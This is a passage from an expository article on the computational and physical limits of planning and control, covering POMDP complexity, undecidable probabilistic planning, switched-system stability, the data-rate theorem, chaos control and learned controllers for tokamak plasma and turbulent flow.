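| Childsnack (45 tasks) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Sokoban (45 tasks) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers (45 tasks) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| All eight domains (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 had solved none of these tasks, so language models have improved quickly. They still used far more computing than the specialised planners, which run on a single processor core. A model that finds no plan also hasn't shown that none exists, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. The results fit the earlier dispute over worst-case hardness, since the theorem is a poor guide to any particular task but each solver still failed on about a third of the tasks.

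### Planning without seeing the whole state

Real controllers often can't observe everything relevant, and their actions may have random effects. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed how much the difficulty of planning depends on what the controller observes.

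A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time if the controller observes the whole state. If the controller observes only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The plan then has to cover every series of observations that might occur, and with two possible observations per step there are more than a billion such series after 30 steps. If the controller observes nothing, the plan is a single list of actions and the problem is only NP-complete. Partial observations therefore make the best plan harder to compute than having no observations, although they never make its results worse.

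The same paper argues that even unlimited computation beforehand is unlikely to yield a policy that a controller can then run efficiently. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't always help either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best unless certain complexity classes are equal. Practical solvers often calculate upper and lower bounds for the case at hand, which show how much a better plan could gain at most.

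A controller with an oracle could query it for the best next action after each observation, without writing out the whole plan. But the oracle's answers could reveal no more about the hidden state than the observations imply.

Planning is harder when several controllers each see something different. If they can't share their observations, planning even a limited time ahead is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP.

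### Planning with no time limit

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem with no limit on the number of steps, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold (*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*).

Planning can be undecidable even for a small system. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) describes a system with seven states, in which each action moves the system at random according to fixed probabilities. The task is to find, without observing the system, a list of actions after which it is in a chosen state with a probability above 1/7. No algorithm can determine, for every set of starting probabilities, whether such a list exists.

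A seven-state machine without randomness would be easy to analyse, but probabilities can have unlimited digits. Rote uses those digits to store two words, much as a neuron with a rational weight stores a stack of bits. Each action adds one piece to the end of each word, and the final probability is above 1/7 exactly when the two words are the same. Determining whether a given set of pieces can produce matching words is Emil Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

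The margin in Rote's construction is extremely small. Before further rescaling, a matching word of n digits puts the result above the threshold by only 10^(−2n)/99. Each letter takes two digits, so the margin for a ten-letter word is about 10^−42, and nobody could run enough trials to detect it. But the problem can be undecidable even when the margin is wide. Chatterjee and Chmelík's *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* cites the result that no algorithm can always tell a case in which some plan is almost certain to succeed from one in which every plan is almost certain to fail. The plans in that result can be any length.

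With a halting oracle, we could decide whether some finite list of actions beats the threshold. We would ask it whether a program that tries every list in turn, and stops at the first one that works, ever halts. If it does, running the program produces the plan, though this may take a very long time.

Without an oracle, a planner can still approximate the best result if it discounts future rewards. Suppose a reward counts for 5 percent less with each step of delay. Everything after step 90 is then worth at most 1 percent of the largest possible total, because 0.95^90 is about 0.01. A planner that looks 90 steps ahead can therefore come within that amount of the best result, and looking further ahead can make the gap as small as desired. Comparing the exact value with an exact threshold is still undecidable. The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability to approximation in general, but the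 2003 journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, claims this only for undiscounted rewards.

Requiring certainty can also make a planning question easier. For a classical system, it is decidable whether some policy is certain to reach a goal, because the answer depends only on the set of states the system might be in, and there are finitely many such sets. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) shows that the corresponding question about quantum systems is undecidable.

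### Switching between stable systems

Many machines follow one set of linear equations at a time and switch between several, as a car does when it changes gear. Switching can make a system unstable even if every set of equations is stable by itself. Suppose a system has two variables, x and y. In mode A, the new x is 2y and the new y is 0. In mode B, the new y is 2x and the new x is 0. Either mode alone brings both variables to zero within two steps. But if the system starts at (1, 0) and alternates between the modes, beginning with B, it moves to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and keeps growing without limit.

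Engineers want to know whether the state stays bounded for every order of switching. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that no algorithm can decide this in general, even for two modes. The proof starts from the question Rote studied, whether some list of actions succeeds with probability above a threshold. It adds a mode that restarts the system after a success and multiplies its state by one over the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and some list succeeds with probability 0.51, each round multiplies the state by 1.02, so it grows about sevenfold in 100 rounds. If no list beats the threshold, the state stays bounded.

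The difficulty lies exactly at the boundary between growth and decay. The joint spectral radius, ρ, is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any order of switching can produce. In the example with modes A and B, ρ is 2. An ordinary program can calculate ever closer upper and lower bounds on ρ. If ρ is 0.98 or 1.02, the bounds eventually show which side of 1 it is on. If ρ is exactly 1, the bounds may keep tightening forever without establishing that ρ is at most 1, and the general problem of determining whether it is at most 1 is undecidable.

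A halting oracle would settle whether ρ is above 1. If it is, some finite pattern of switching makes the system grow each time the pattern repeats, so a program can search for such a pattern and halt when it finds one. Testing repeating patterns can't settle every question about stability, though. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that some systems with two modes and two variables return to zero under every repeating pattern but not under some pattern that never repeats.

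Approximating ρ is slow in the worst case, since no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. In practice, approximation often isn't needed. *Improved invariant polytope algorithm and applications* (Mejstrik, 2018) describes a program that finds the exact value of ρ for most sets of matrices with up to 25 variables, or up to 3,000 if no entry is negative. The program picks a candidate for the worst pattern, divides out the growth from that pattern, and then tries to build a region that no mode can push the state out of. If it succeeds, the candidate is proven to be the worst pattern. An engineer can also avoid the boundary by designing the system so that ρ is well below 1.

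### An input that never arrives

Even with a perfect plan, a controller can fail because its actions don't affect the thing it wants to change. Suppose a system follows the rules

x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t
y_(t+1) = 2y_t,

where u_t is the control input. The controller can give x any value it likes, but u never reaches y, either directly or through x. If y starts at 1, it is 1,024 after ten steps whatever the controller does. Engineers call such a system uncontrollable. Its future is perfectly predictable, so neither a better model nor an oracle would help.

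Adding one connection can change this. If the second rule is y_(t+1) = 2y_t + x_t, the input affects y one step after it affects x. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, an input of −4 makes x = −4 and y = 2. On the next step, y becomes 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, and an input of 4 brings x back to 0. In the 1960s, Rudolf Kalman gave a general test for linear systems, which checks whether the direct and delayed effects of the inputs can together move the state in every direction. Any computer can do the calculation. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (1999) that basic questions about stability and controllability are undecidable or intractable for systems that switch between rules, even in simple cases.

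An input can also reach its target but be far too weak to control it, which is why nobody can prevent an eclipse. Tilting the Moon's orbit enough to shift part of it by 3,500 kilometres, the Moon's diameter, would require a sideways change in velocity of about nine metres per second. A rocket with a thrust of 75 million newtons, about that of SpaceX's Starship, would have to fire for nearly 300 million years to produce that change.

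### One bit per step

A controller also needs information about the system it controls, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. In the system x_(t+1) = 2x_t + u_t + w_t, any error doubles at each step, and w_t is an unknown disturbance between −d and d. A sensor measures x and sends the controller R bits per step.

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width W. The sensor's R bits can divide this interval into 2^R parts and identify the right one. The part then doubles in width, and the disturbance adds 2d, so the next interval has width

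2W/2^R + 2d.

The input moves the whole interval but can't make it narrower. With one bit per step, the message halves the width and the doubling restores it, so the disturbance makes the interval 2d wider at every step, without limit. With two bits, the width halves overall before the disturbance is added, so it settles at 4d. Messages that average slightly more than one bit per step are enough to keep the error bounded, though perhaps not small.

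In the general theorem, which several groups proved around 2004, a linear system with growth factors λ_1, λ_2 and so on needs more than

log₂|λ_1| + log₂|λ_2| + ...

bits per step, counting only the factors larger than 1. The proof compares the volume of possible states with the number of different messages, and never mentions how the controller computes its response. A controller with a halting oracle needs just as many bits.

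The rate at which errors grow limits control much less than it limits weather forecasting. To forecast over a period in which errors double 100 times, a forecaster needs about 100 extra binary digits of the starting state at the outset. A controller can receive those digits over time, at a little over one per doubling, as the effect of each grows large enough to measure.

### Enough different responses

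W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published a more general counting argument in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a machine can have 12 different faults, and for any fixed response each fault leads to a different outcome. An operator with three responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes to four at best, because each response can turn at most one fault into any given outcome. To get the same good result every time, the operator needs 12 responses. If variety is measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

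Ashby's result applies only when different faults lead to different outcomes. A thick wall, by contrast, keeps a room's temperature steady through many kinds of weather without any adjustment. Engineers can therefore give the controller more responses or reduce the variety of disturbances that reach the system, and the second is often cheaper.

### Strength and delay

The system whose error doubles shows two more limits. Suppose the input must stay between −1 and 1. If x is exactly 1 and there is no disturbance, an input of −1 holds it there, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. If x is 1.01, even the strongest input lets it grow to 1.02, then 1.04, then 1.08, and no later input can bring it back, so the controller has to act before x passes 1.

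Delay makes this harder. If the controller's measurements are k steps old, disturbances since then have been doubling unseen, and their combined effect can be as large as

d(1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k) = d(2^(k+1) − 1).

With no delay, a disturbance of 0.001 causes an error of at most 0.001. With a delay of ten steps, the error can reach 2.047, which is too large for an input limited to 1 to correct. A faster computer removes only the delay that comes from computing. Signals still take time to travel, and valves and motors take time to move.

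### Holding a chaotic orbit

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular motion. Chaotic systems usually contain many regular motions that would repeat forever if undisturbed. These motions are unstable, so the system never stays near one for long, but it keeps coming back. When the system approaches the desired motion, the method adjusts one of the system's parameters slightly to keep it there.

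The logistic map, which the optical neural network learned to imitate, is a simple example:

x_(n+1) = r x_n (1 − x_n), with r = 3.9.

A starting value known to three decimal places is no use for predicting x 50 steps later. But if x is exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.74359, it stays there. Near that point, a small error e becomes about −1.9e at the next step. Raising r by a small amount s adds about 0.191s to the next value. To cancel the error, the controller therefore chooses

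s = (1.9/0.191) e ≈ 10e.

If x is too high by 0.01, the controller raises r from 3.9 to just under 4.0 for one step. This makes the next error −0.0009 instead of about −0.02, and one more correction reduces it to less than 0.00001 in size. If the controller may change r by at most 0.1, it can correct x only when x is within about 0.01 of the target. It waits until the chaotic motion brings x into this range, which usually happens within a few hundred steps.

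Once the controller has caught the system, we can predict that x will be very close to 0.744 a thousand steps later. The controller itself needs to predict only one step ahead. It does this with two numbers, 1.9 and 0.191, which an experimenter can estimate by watching the system near the target, without knowing its equations. By the data-rate theorem, holding the system there takes about 0.93 bits per step (the base-2 logarithm of 1.9), slightly less than the 1 bit needed when the error doubles at each step.

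The method wouldn't easily extend to the weather. The atmosphere has many unstable directions, and a controller would have to measure and influence all the important ones before errors in them grew too large to correct.

### Learned controllers for plasma and turbulent flow

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation to control the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It had to be small to make each decision within 100 microseconds. A much larger network could help during training because it didn't have to run on the machine.

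Allen Wang and colleagues reported a harder test on TCV in *Nature Communications* in 2025. At the end of a run, operators have to reduce the plasma's current and energy without triggering an instability that could dump the remaining energy into the walls. This phase is difficult to simulate, so Wang's team built a model that combined physical equations with neural networks and trained it on 311 earlier runs, only five of which were in the high-performance range most relevant to a reactor. The team then used reinforcement learning on many plausible versions of the model at once to find ways to shut down the plasma that avoided the known instabilities in most versions.

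On the real machine, these shutdowns left significantly less current and energy in the plasma at the moment it ended. The team also predicted in advance how a run with 20 percent more current than the baseline would go, and the model handled this small extrapolation. Computing power made it possible to practise on many versions of the model, but data seems to have been the main constraint. There were only five high-performance runs to learn from, so a faster computer could explore the remaining uncertainty more thoroughly but not reduce it much.

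Actuators probably mattered more in a 2025 study of turbulent air by Bernat Font and colleagues, though it was done entirely in simulation. When air separates from a surface, it can leave a bubble of slow, reversed flow that increases drag. The study used small jets to shrink the bubble. Conventional jets pulsing at a fixed rhythm reduced its area by 6.8 percent, and jets adjusted by a controller trained with reinforcement learning reduced it by 9.0 percent.

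Computation limited the training, because simulating turbulence in detail takes a lot of it. Font's team trained the controller on a coarse grid and found that it still worked on a fine one. But both methods left more than 90 percent of the bubble in place, which suggests that the jets were the larger constraint. There might be a much better way to use the same jets, and more computing power could help search for it. If there isn't, only stronger or better-placed jets would shrink the bubble much further.
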